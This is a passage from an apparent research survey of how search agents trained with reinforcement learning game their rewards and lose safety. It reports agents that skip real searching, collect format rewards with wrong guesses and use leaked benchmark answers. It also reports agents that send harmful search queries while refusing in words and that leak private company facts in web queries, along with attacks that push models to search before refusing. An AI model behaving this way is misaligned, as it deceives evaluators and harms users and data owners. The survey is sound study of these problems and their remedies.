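In conversational search, some teams compare the model's query with a reference rewrite that spells out what the user meant in context. ChatR1, an agent that Mo and colleagues used for comparison, needs such rewrites for its reward. With three billion parameters, it beat their own agent on all three datasets for which they had its scores, including TopiOCQA, where its F1 was 29.4 against 25.2. Mo's team suggests that the rewrites helped the small model work out what users wanted. With seven billion parameters, however, ChatR1 scored 30.6 on TopiOCQA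 and their agent scored 40.3. A reference rewrite is also another stored label, written by a person or model that had to decide what the user meant.

#### Paying the agent to ask

Mo and colleagues score the agent's actions on turns annotated with a particular action. The agent earns 1 for the right action and loses 0.5 for a wrong one. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from asking or declining all the time. Only one of the four conversation sets, INSCIT, has these annotations.

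Adding this reward raised the agent's accuracy from 3.7% to 83.2% on turns that called for clarification, but only from 1.4% to 11.5% on turns without an available answer. Putting all the actions inside one shared tag, instead of giving each its own, lowered the figures to 78.4% and 7.0%.

These gains look smaller next to newer models. Without this training, Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters scored between 80% and 84% on clarification. The agent used the older Qwen2.5, so a team starting from a recent model might get most of the clarifying behaviour without a special reward.

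No person answered the agent's clarifying questions in this experiment. The system added the agent's question to the search query and used it in place of the user's question when writing the answer. On INSCIT, this raised NDCG@3 by 3.9 points and F1 by 5.8. The result shows that the agent's questions point towards the labelled interpretation more often than the users' original words did, but not that a person would find the questions helpful or that the agent would search well after an unexpected reply.

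On INSCIT, adding the action reward raised F1 from 24.3 to 30.1 but slightly lowered the judge model's score, from 60.3 to 58.5, which is a reason for caution about the F1 gain. On QReCC, which lacks INSCIT's ambiguous turns, adding the reward lowered both scores.

#### Using the injection check as a reward

The check that Jiang and colleagues used to measure injection could become part of the reward. For each query, a second model would delete every fact that the question doesn't support, and the training system would run both versions and use the lower score as the reward. The reward for *Kelver Bridge opened 1932* would then be no higher than for *Kelver Bridge opened*, so guessing the year would bring no gain. This would require a second search and a call to another model for every query. Unless the deletion spared synonyms and technical terms, it would also stop the rewriter from learning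 the vocabulary that makes it useful.

#### What a direct test would need

The experiments by the teams of Jiang, Mo and Li did not directly test whether the queries matched what users meant. Each team measured success with stored labels, in Mo's case together with a judge model, and none reports asking the people who asked the questions whether the results were what they wanted. The argument that training favours the expected answer therefore rests on the form of the reward, the injection rates and individual examples. The experiments did not measure how large the effect is on real users.

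Researchers could test this in a small study. They could collect questions with several plausible meanings and have each participant record what they meant before seeing any results. They could then compare the participants' own wording, an untrained rewriter and a trained one by how often the results matched the recorded meaning. If the trained rewriter did better on the most common meaning and worse on the others, real data would show the same pattern as the invented numbers about *The Outsider*. The study could start with AmbigNQ's questions as originally worded.

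## How do search agents earn the reward without doing the search well?

A query rewriter can earn a reward without finding anything out by putting a guessed answer into its query. This is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as written but not as intended. When the objective is an RL reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. The rewriter doesn't have to intend to cheat, because training makes whatever scored well more likely.

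Training discourages ordinary errors because they lose reward, but it reinforces gaming the reward because that earns more of it. In an invented example, an agent is asked which university the designer of the Kelver Bridge attended. It scores 0 if it finds the right biography but misreads it, and 1 if it ignores the biography and names the right university from memory.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a hack more exactly for science and mathematics problems, as a solution whose answer is correct but which uses a shortcut in place of an essential step that the problem was meant to test. Unusual methods and guesses at unimportant intermediate values do not count as hacks. Testing candidate answers is legitimate if the solver checks all of them, but is a hack if the solver stops at the first one that fits.

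A search agent's essential step is finding evidence for its answer, but in training experiments, agents have neglected this step to collect side rewards. Most of the evidence that agents answer from memory, find leaked answers or confirm guesses comes from tests of finished models, which can't show that the reward taught these behaviours.

### Searching for show

If an agent already knows an answer, it earns the same outcome reward whether it reads the search results or ignores them. It may search anyway because it was prompted to or learned to from examples. Some training also rewards the act of searching. The first stage of R1-Searcher's training, for instance, rewarded making a search, however useless the query. Searching without using the results is sometimes called tool-call hacking.

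The final score doesn't show whether an agent used its search results. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of his own training runs, describes two versions of an agent with the same exact-match score. One answered from what it found, and the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. Their scores would differ on questions about facts the model had never memorised.

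A no-retrieval baseline measures how much reward a model can earn from memory alone. Cai and colleagues switched off search and gave models 3,869 questions, most of which require several steps. They had already removed 256 questions that an agent answered without choosing to search. The table shows exact-match scores in percent.

| Model | No search | Same questions, one agent with search |
|---|---|---|
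| DeepSeek | 36.65 | 37.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58 | 31.38 |

Search added 12.8 points for Qwen3-32B but only 0.6 for DeepSeek. The search agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the paper doesn't specify which DeepSeek version was tested without search, so the two DeepSeek scores may come from different models. The questions answered correctly may also differ between the two tests, since searching can correct some answers and spoil others. On F1, DeepSeek's gain was about three points.

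Cai's team interprets DeepSeek's score as a sign that its training data overlapped with the test questions. But a model trained on Wikipedia could have learned many of these facts without seeing the questions. The baseline shows how much of the reward an agent could have earned by searching without relying on the results, but not whether any agent did this.

#### Making the search necessary

One remedy is to train on questions that the model can't answer from memory. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *QuarkMedSearch* for an agent that researches medical questions in Chinese. They start from rare diseases and little-known drugs, which a model is less likely to have memorised. An agent then adds facts from the web to each question, and a strong Qwen model tries to answer it without tools. If the Qwen model can work out the key facts, the agent makes the question harder. The team keeps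 a question only once it takes more than ten steps, and then replaces names, places and dates with descriptions.

The finished questions require a lot of searching. An existing search agent averaged 27.2 tool calls on a sample of 500, compared with 32.3 on BrowseComp, counting only questions it solved at least once. However, Lin's team did not train a second agent on unscreened questions, so it isn't clear how much the screening changed the trained agent's habits. The screening would also need repeating for a base model that knows more than the Qwen model.

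Another remedy is to check whether each search was needed. Cai and colleagues did this when collecting example attempts for a small search model to copy. If a stronger model had searched twice, they reran it with a limit of one search and kept the two-search example only if the shorter attempt failed. Training on the selected examples raised the whole system's exact match from 39.18% to 41.81%, though other choices about the examples contributed to that gain. The same check could work in RL, but it would require extra attempts at every question.

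A more direct way to test whether an agent uses the evidence is to alter it. In the bridge example, a tester could change the university named in the biography and run the agent again. If the answer didn't change, the agent probably hadn't relied on the page. This test works best with invented or obscure facts, because a good reader would reject an obviously false page about a famous person.

A simpler approach is to reward answers whose words appear in the retrieved text, as Verma did. An answer from memory can still pass if a retrieved page happens to mention it. An agent can also pursue this added reward at the expense of correct answers.

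### Collecting side rewards

Rewards for individual searches and for correct format can help training, but they may be easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer.

Lin and colleagues first trained their agent with a reward for correctness plus a small one for correct format. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear upward trend. According to the team, models trained this way learn to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before they run out of room for text, because a well-formatted wrong answer still earns some reward.

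Long searches give an agent an especially strong incentive to answer early just to collect the format reward. After supervised fine-tuning and before RL, the agent finished within its limits on only 58% of the English BrowseComp questions and 68% of the Chinese ones. Stopping early with any answer would therefore have earned the format reward on many questions where the agent had earned nothing.

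The team's solution was to gate the format reward, which means paying it only when the answer is correct:

| Final answer | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the gated reward, correctness and format improved together in the training curves, but there are no final test scores for the agent trained on the ungated reward. The gated agent's accuracy on 140 medical questions rose from 52.2% before RL to 55.7% after it, or about five more questions.

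#### Added and gated rewards on the same attempts

This invented example shows why a small format reward can do so much damage. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a hard question. Three run out of room before answering, and one stops early with a wrong guess in the correct format. The added reward is 0.8 for a right answer plus 0.2 for correct format. The gated reward is the one in the table above. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

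| Attempt | Added reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Still searching when it ran out of room | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) |
| Still searching when it ran out of room | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) |
| Still searching when it ran out of room | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) |
| Wrong guess, correct format | 0.2 (+1.73) | 0 (0) |

With the added reward, training reinforces the wrong guess as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. Shrinking the format reward would not change the advantages, as with the coverage bonus in tied groups. This may be why Lin's team found that the agent pursued the format reward even when it was a small fraction of the total.

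The added and gated rewards produce similar advantages when some attempts succeed. Suppose the four attempts are a right answer in the correct format, a right answer in the wrong format, a wrong answer in the correct format and an unfinished search. The advantages are +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21 with the added reward, and +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99 with the gated one. The harm therefore comes mainly from questions that the agent can't yet answer. If it succeeds on 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts, the size that Lin's team used, contain no right answer.

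Lin and colleagues' conclusion that RL will always exploit the weakest signal in a reward is too strong, because the ungated format reward that Jin's team tried mostly helped base models. Jin's agents made only a few searches per question, so they had less to gain from stopping early, and the base models had more to learn about the format.

#### Too much searching and too little

The same problem arises when the side reward is for using search tools. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge model, not an agent that answers questions. It reads two long responses, can look up facts in Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical papers, and picks the better response. The reward is

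reward = judgement + 0.5 × tool choice, if the judgement is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The judgement score is 1 if the model picks the better response, and the tool-choice score is 1 if it uses a suitable source. Hu's team compared this gated reward, which counts tool choice only when the judgement is right, with two alternatives. When they rewarded only the judgement, the model avoided the tools and its accuracy dropped noticeably. When they rewarded tool choice whether or not the judgement was right, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. The paper supports these two findings with reward curves and descriptions, not search counts. The model trained with the gated reward reached an average accuracy of 91.3% on three test sets.

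Random guessing between two responses is right half the time, and a rival judge trained on the same data without tools reached 68% accuracy. This could explain why the model stopped searching when the reward covered only the judgement.

Verma's own four-billion-parameter question-answering agent instead searched too much. When trained on F1 alone, it issued many near-duplicate searches without answering any better, and its training collapsed. He reasons that extra searches occasionally help and rarely do harm, so their number drifts upward unless something discourages them. An outcome reward doesn't penalize searching, so how much an agent searches probably depends on the task and the search limit. Search-R1, which also trained on the outcome alone, searched little when it had only four turns.

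To control the searching, Verma used a reward with five parts:

reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

None of the four extra reward terms depends on whether the answer is right. The grounding term measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved text, and the other three penalise tool calls, repeated queries and malformed requests. The table shows the results.

| Training step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions |
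|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor |

At step 1,000 the agent made about one query per question and had a grounding score of about 88%, so it looked efficient and well supported even as its answers got worse. Verma doubled the maximum length of an attempt, but training collapsed again, so he blamed the structure of the reward. The seven-point fall in exact match may be partly noise, because he tested early versions on about 36 questions per dataset and calculated that a score from a sample that small can be off by 16 points in either direction.

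His solution was also a gate, but one that opens gradually:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight on the extra terms is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. In a later comparison, an agent trained without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so something besides the missing gate must have contributed to the original collapse.

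Verma's better argument for a smooth gate is that it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good searching. He also argues that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but RL never takes the reward's gradient, and the all-or-nothing gate in *QuarkMedSearch* worked.

With gating, the agent learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it is wrong, because the gate stays closed. Verma therefore recommends supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier questions before adding a gate. His gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a failed attempt with thirty repeated searches scores the same as one with two. This does little to discourage wasted searches on questions that the agent can't answer.

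### Finding the test's answers online

A search agent with access to the open web can find the answers to the test it is taking, because the web contains copies of published tests and records of how earlier agents solved them. Finding an existing solution is usually fine in everyday use, but in a test it means the score no longer measures how well the agent does research.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with five openly available agents. A program flagged searches and page visits connected with the test, and a language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. The team also ran the agents with a filter that blocked known sources of the answers. The table gives the results in percent.

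| Agent | Questions affected | Accuracy on them, unfiltered | Accuracy on them, filtered | Accuracy on all questions, unfiltered | Accuracy on all questions, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
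| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |

Agents-A1 lost the most accuracy when the filter was applied. The test appears to be BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, so about 142 were affected. Agents-A1 answered about 130 of these correctly without the filter and 66 with it. The leak did not change the ranking of the five agents, but it made Agents-A1 look less than one point behind Apodex-mini when it was almost six points behind.

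With the filter on, the agents still solved between 46% and 76% of the affected questions, so they hadn't always needed the leaked answer. Three of the five agents lost 0.6 points or less on the whole test.

These results come from finished agents, so they don't show that RL taught the agents to look for leaked answers. A query that repeats a test question's wording may bring up a page that contains the question, even if the agent wasn't looking for one. But training could reinforce such queries if the training questions were public and the agent searched the live web, since a copied answer would earn the full outcome reward. Using newly written questions or a stored snapshot of the web reduces this risk.

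The filter from Pang's team blocks sites and addresses known to hold the test and removes search queries and results that mention it by name. The team also restricts the agent's access to local files. Rules like these can't catch a copy of the test on an unlisted page. The team's nine-billion-parameter agent scored 61.6% on BrowseComp with the filter on. Many of the rival scores in the paper's main comparison come from other teams' reports, so some of them may include leaked answers.

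### Guessing first and then looking for confirmation

A filter can't remove answers that a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues gave models the BrowseComp questions without access to the web or files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them correctly, while open models built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 1.5%. The team suggests that a strong model may guess candidates that meet some of a question's conditions and then use search only to verify them. This is a conjecture, because a test without search can't show how the model would have searched.

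Scores on newer questions are consistent with agents relying on memory. The title of the paper that introduced LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 test, raises the question of whether agents are searching or just verifying what they already know. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% on BrowseComp and 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp, and the agent from Pang's team scored 61.6% and 31.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 59.2% to 51.0%. The newer test may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

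An agent can guess an answer and then check it without gaming the reward, just as people research by testing hypotheses, as long as the check could have ruled the guess out. Suppose a question describes an engineer by four facts, and the agent guesses Ada Morrow. Confirming all four would give it good grounds for its answer, but confirming only that she designed bridges would not, because hundreds of other engineers did too.

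Ren and colleagues found that finished models often take such shortcuts outside search too. Their automatic judge classed 2.2% of solutions to common problems as hacks, compared with 28.3% for Olympiad problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. In chemistry, 60% of the hacks were guessed answers, typically a compound the model recalled and then checked against the data in the question. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate.

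These rates are rough. Compared with subject experts' labels, the judge missed 39% of the hacks, and the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. Ren's team calls its rates lower bounds because the judge flagged slightly fewer solutions overall than the experts did.

Rewards for the final answer may cause search agents to guess an answer and then confirm it, but this remains a conjecture. Such a reward is the same for a lucky guess confirmed on one point as for a thorough search, and guessing takes fewer turns, so the agent is less likely to run out of room. However, Pang's team attributes the behaviour to the growing breadth of what models know, and Ren's team studied the shortcuts without training any models. To test the conjecture, researchers could train two agents from the same model, rewarding one only for its answer and the other also for finding evidence on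 every condition. They could then compare how often each agent named its final answer before finding any evidence for it.

Better training questions can reduce the reward for careless guessing, whatever causes the guessing. Pang and colleagues wrote questions whose clues each fit many candidates but together identify the target. They mixed in distractor clues that fit even more candidates, so a guess checked against a single clue is usually wrong and earns nothing. If a test agent solved a question in a few tool calls, they weakened or replaced the clues that were easy to search for.

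Instructions given when a model is used can also reduce shortcuts. Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to decline when it had no valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it declined 27.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers that relied on a shortcut fell from 9.4% of the problems to 2.1%, but properly derived ones also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction removed almost as many properly derived answers as shortcut-based ones.

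## Does training for search success weaken refusals and privacy?

Researchers often train search agents from models that have already learned other behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, and a reward for correct answers does not measure whether the model keeps that behaviour.

Question sets such as HotpotQA aren't meant to contain dangerous requests, so a refusal earns nothing during training. Searching promptly in the question's own words often earns the full reward. Because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, updates that strengthen this habit on trivia questions can also strengthen it on a request for help with money laundering. The KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point, gives limited protection because training computes it only on the training questions.

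The reward can directly favour leaking private information. Suppose an agent searches both a company's files and the web. A query that includes a detail from the files may find the right web page sooner and so earn more reward, even though it reveals the detail to an outside search engine.

### Refusing in words but not in queries

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. All four had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The researchers used PPO and GRPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, rewarding correct answers, correct format and searches that found the answer.

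A judge model then scored each model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. It scored how firmly the model refused, how safe the whole response was, and how safe each search query was. The team also tested the models with attacks designed to make them search before they could refuse.

The table shows the two smallest models. The trained models used a local copy of Wikipedia. Their scores under attack are averages over four versions of the attack, excluding a fifth that keeps refusal scores high by design.

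| Model | Refusal | Response safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before search training | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen 7B, after | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, before, under attack | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, after, under attack | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B, before search training | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama 3B, after | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, before, under attack | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
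| Llama 3B, after, under attack | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |

Search training hardly changed the refusals when there was no attack. A Qwen model without instruction tuning scored only 38.5 on refusal, so the refusals came from the earlier instruction tuning.

The models' search queries were less safe than their refusal scores suggest. The trained Llama model scored 97.1 for refusals but only 41.3 for query safety, so it could refuse a request in its answer and still send a harmful search. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 and 22.8. Evaluating only the final answer would miss these harmful searches.

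The paper's headline claim is that search training cut query safety by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the instruction-tuned models. But those percentages match the drop in the search-trained models' own scores when they are attacked. Qwen's score fell from 72.3 to 22.7 in the worst case, and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4 when it searched with Google. The instruction-tuned models also do badly under attack. In the table, search training accounts for a loss of about seven points for Qwen and six for Llama. Even these differences are rough, because the instruction-tuned models' scores under attack come from a separate experiment.

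The evidence that this training makes a model's queries less safe under attack is stronger than the evidence for how much less safe they become. Yang's team ran each combination of model, algorithm and search engine only once, but reports the drop in safety across model sizes and with both algorithms. The trained models also tended to follow one harmful query with more specific ones.

Yang and colleagues think that the two stages of training conflict. Instruction tuning teaches a model to turn a request about money laundering into a search for its legal consequences, while search training rewards queries that stay close to the request. Results from copies of the models saved during training fit this explanation. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on Natural Questions rose as query safety under attack fell.

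### The effect of search and the effect of training

Access to a search engine can make a model less safe even without further training, because the model may repeat harmful details from the pages it retrieves. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) and *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separate this effect from that of training. The next table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model rated harmful, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The first three rows come from *SafeSearch* and the last two from *COMPASS*.

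| Model and training | No search | Search, before training | Search, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PPO | 49.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 37.4 | 46.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 37.4 | 46.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Search-R1 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Search-R1 | 19.1 | 27.3 | 43.9 |

Access to search raised the rate of harmful responses by 6 to 11 points for every model. Training on right answers added another 5 to 17 points in four of the five rows. The rates are high partly because one of the three sets consists of requests disguised to get past refusals, and the Qwen 7B model gave harmful responses to more than 80% of those even without search.

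The GRPO row shows the opposite result, which conflicts with the finding by Yang's team that GRPO produced more harmful queries than PPO. The KL penalty may explain this. Zhan's team raised it to 0.05, 50 times the setting Yang's team used, to keep GRPO stable. If this run also used that setting, the stronger penalty may have kept the model closer to its original refusal behavior.

### Adding safety to the reward

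Zhan and colleagues mixed the 79,168 ordinary training questions with 12,204 harmful requests. Ordinary questions still earned exact match. For a harmful request, the reward was

reward = 0.5 × (response score + 0.01 × sum of query scores)

An unsafe response scores −1.5. A safe one scores 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is, so a response that offers legal alternatives scores higher than a refusal alone. Each safe query scores +1 and each unsafe query −3.5, with later queries counting slightly less.

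With PPO, the seven-billion-weight agent's rate of harmful responses fell from 32.4%, 36.3% and 87.3% on the three sets to 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 54.9% on TriviaQA and rose by about two points on both HotpotQA and Bamboogle. The three-billion-weight agent improved less and still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

Much of the gain came from searching less. On the first set, the agent searched in response to 72.8% of the harmful requests without the safety reward and 21.8% with it.

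The query score adds only about 0.02 to the reward when a safe query replaces an unsafe one, whereas replacing an unsafe response with the best safe one adds 2.75. Yet the harmful rate on the first set was 8.9% without the query score and 2.2% with it. PPO can assign the score to the query's tokens, which may make it more effective than its size suggests, but some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

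The accuracy tests used trivia and multi-step factual questions, so they don't show whether the agent now refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

#### A less flattering repeat

Shen and colleagues trained agents with the same method. Their Qwen agent had an average harmful rate of 20.0%, compared with 57.8% for Search-R1, and its exact match was one point lower. Their Llama agent's harmful rate was 24.8%, worse than the 19.1% for plain Llama without search.

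Different judges explain part of the gap. On the first set, the plain Qwen model had a harmful rate of 24.7% in this experiment and 16.2% in the original one. Shen's team may also have tuned its own method more carefully than the rival method it was testing.

COMPASS searches for attempts that end in a harmful response, finds the first step that went wrong, and writes a safer alternative. It then trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe steps with a form of DPO, instead of adding a term to an RL reward. Using 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions, it reduced the average harmful rate to 18.0% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama.

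The Qwen agent averaged 35.3% exact match, against 34.1% for Search-R1. But the gain came from Bamboogle, where the agent answered nine more of the 125 questions correctly, and it scored three points lower on TriviaQA.

Filters outside the agent helped less. When Shen's team used a separate 120-billion-parameter model to block unsafe queries, the untrained Qwen agent's harmful rate fell only from 52.1% to 43.5%. An agent can still write a harmful response from memory or after a series of harmless-looking searches.

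#### A penalty that needs no harmful examples

Yang and colleagues instead measured the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes as it writes. They compared this state just before harmful queries and just before harmless ones, and took the average difference as a "harmful direction". By the end of training, the models' states pointed about 2.5 times as far in this direction as those of the instruction-tuned models. The reward then became

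reward = answer reward − 16 × max(0, alignment with the harmful direction)

A frozen copy of the original model computes the alignment from the text before the query, so the penalty depends on the question and the reasoning that lead to a search, not on the query itself.

All the training questions were harmless, but about one query in ten was slightly aligned with the harmful direction, by 0.04 on average. Multiplying that by 16 gives a penalty of 0.64, more than half the reward for a right answer.

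The penalty brought query safety under attack to 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the instruction-tuned models' 37.0 and 22.5, with little loss of accuracy. This restores the original level of safety, which was already low under attack. A control using a random direction had no effect, but it is a weak control because no training query aligned with that direction, so the penalty was always zero.

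### Private facts in outside queries

Each query an agent sends to a web search engine can reveal something about the person or company using the agent. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 chains of linked questions. Most chains mix questions about a fictional company's private files with questions about public web pages, and each answer helps identify what the next question is about.

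In one example, a retailer's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, according to the private files. The agent searches twice for this growth figure, then includes "15%" in a later query about a different subject. No single query reveals the fact, but someone who sees all three could work it out. Gurung's team calls this the mosaic effect.

A language model plays the part of an observer who sees only the web queries, in order. The team measures three kinds of leakage:

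- Intent leakage: the observer can tell what the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage: the observer can answer a question about the private files when given the question.
- Full-information leakage: the observer can state a true private fact without being given a question.

The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of chains for which the observer gets any private answer or fact at least partly right. It does not account for intent.

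The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for finding and choosing the right documents. The table also shows a version trained with privacy in the reward, and the effect of an instruction that warns the model about leaks. All figures are percentages.

| Training and instruction | Chains fully solved | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
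| None | 48.7 | 34.0 | 51.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| None, with instruction | 44.5 | 25.5 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| RL for the task | 59.3 | 51.8 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 17.1 |
| RL for the task, with instruction | 58.9 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 28.9 | 18.6 |
| RL for task and privacy | 58.1 | 6.5 | 24.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| RL for task and privacy, with instruction | 57.4 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Training only for the task increased all three kinds of leakage, partly because the agent sent more web queries (7.4 per chain instead of 3.8), which gave the observer more information. The instruction reduced leakage before this training but not after it.

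#### How the privacy reward works

Checking every query against all the private files would be too slow during training, so Gurung and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability *P* that a set of queries leaks something. Each time the agent sends a batch of queries, two costs apply:

direct cost = max(0, *P*(this batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(recent batches with this one) − max(*P*(recent batches without it), 0.5))

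Training subtracts the larger of the direct and mosaic penalties from the reward. Suppose a batch has a leak probability of 0.3 alone, the earlier batches have 0.4, and all of them together have 0.9. The direct penalty is 0 and the mosaic penalty is 0.4, so the agent is penalized for the combination. Privacy leakage was 15.1% after training with only the direct penalty, compared with 6.5% with both.

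The penalty for leaking private information is at most 0.5, which is small compared with the task reward. A search that finds the right document earns 1.25, and one that looks in the right place but misses it earns 0.25. A search that finds the document but leaks still earns at least 0.75. The agent therefore has a reason to search privately when it can still find the document that way, but not to give up the document to avoid a leak.

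The trained agent mostly learned to leave out identifying details. The company's name appeared in 16.8% of its web queries, down from 42.9% before training, while the share of chains it solved fell by about one point.

Privacy training worked less well against a stronger observer. On 100 test chains, Claude Opus 4.7 found privacy leakage in 14.3% of cases and could tell what the agent was researching in 75.7%. The training would give little protection to a company that wants to hide its interest in a subject as well as its figures.

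A simple filter that stripped web queries of names and figures the agent had seen in the private files also cut the task-trained agent's leakage from 51.8% to 17.1%, and solved chains fell by only two points. Combining the filter with privacy training brought leakage down to 2.0%.

These rates probably overstate what most outsiders could learn, because the observer sees every query for a task and nothing else. A real search provider might see only some of them, mixed with other people's searches. Each training result also comes from a single run, though two other small models also leaked more after task training and less when the reward included privacy.

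### Larger models and commercial agents

The privacy instruction had different effects on models from other developers. Gurung's team found that Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights and no extra training, solved 63.6% of the chains with 9.7% leakage. The instruction cut its leakage to 1.9% and its solved chains to 60.8%, which is still better than the trained four-billion-weight agents managed. With StepFun-3.5-Flash, the instruction made almost no difference (39.6% without it and 39.9% with it). A team that starts from a model that leaks less may need less privacy training, but none of these experiments shows whether leakage would stay low after RL for search success.

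The four teams trained only open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, most with fewer than 10 billion. They did not test commercial search agents, whose developers may add safety training after search training or filter queries before sending them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such safeguards could catch the problems they found. Developers can check whether they do by repeating their refusal tests after search training and scoring the queries as well as the answers.
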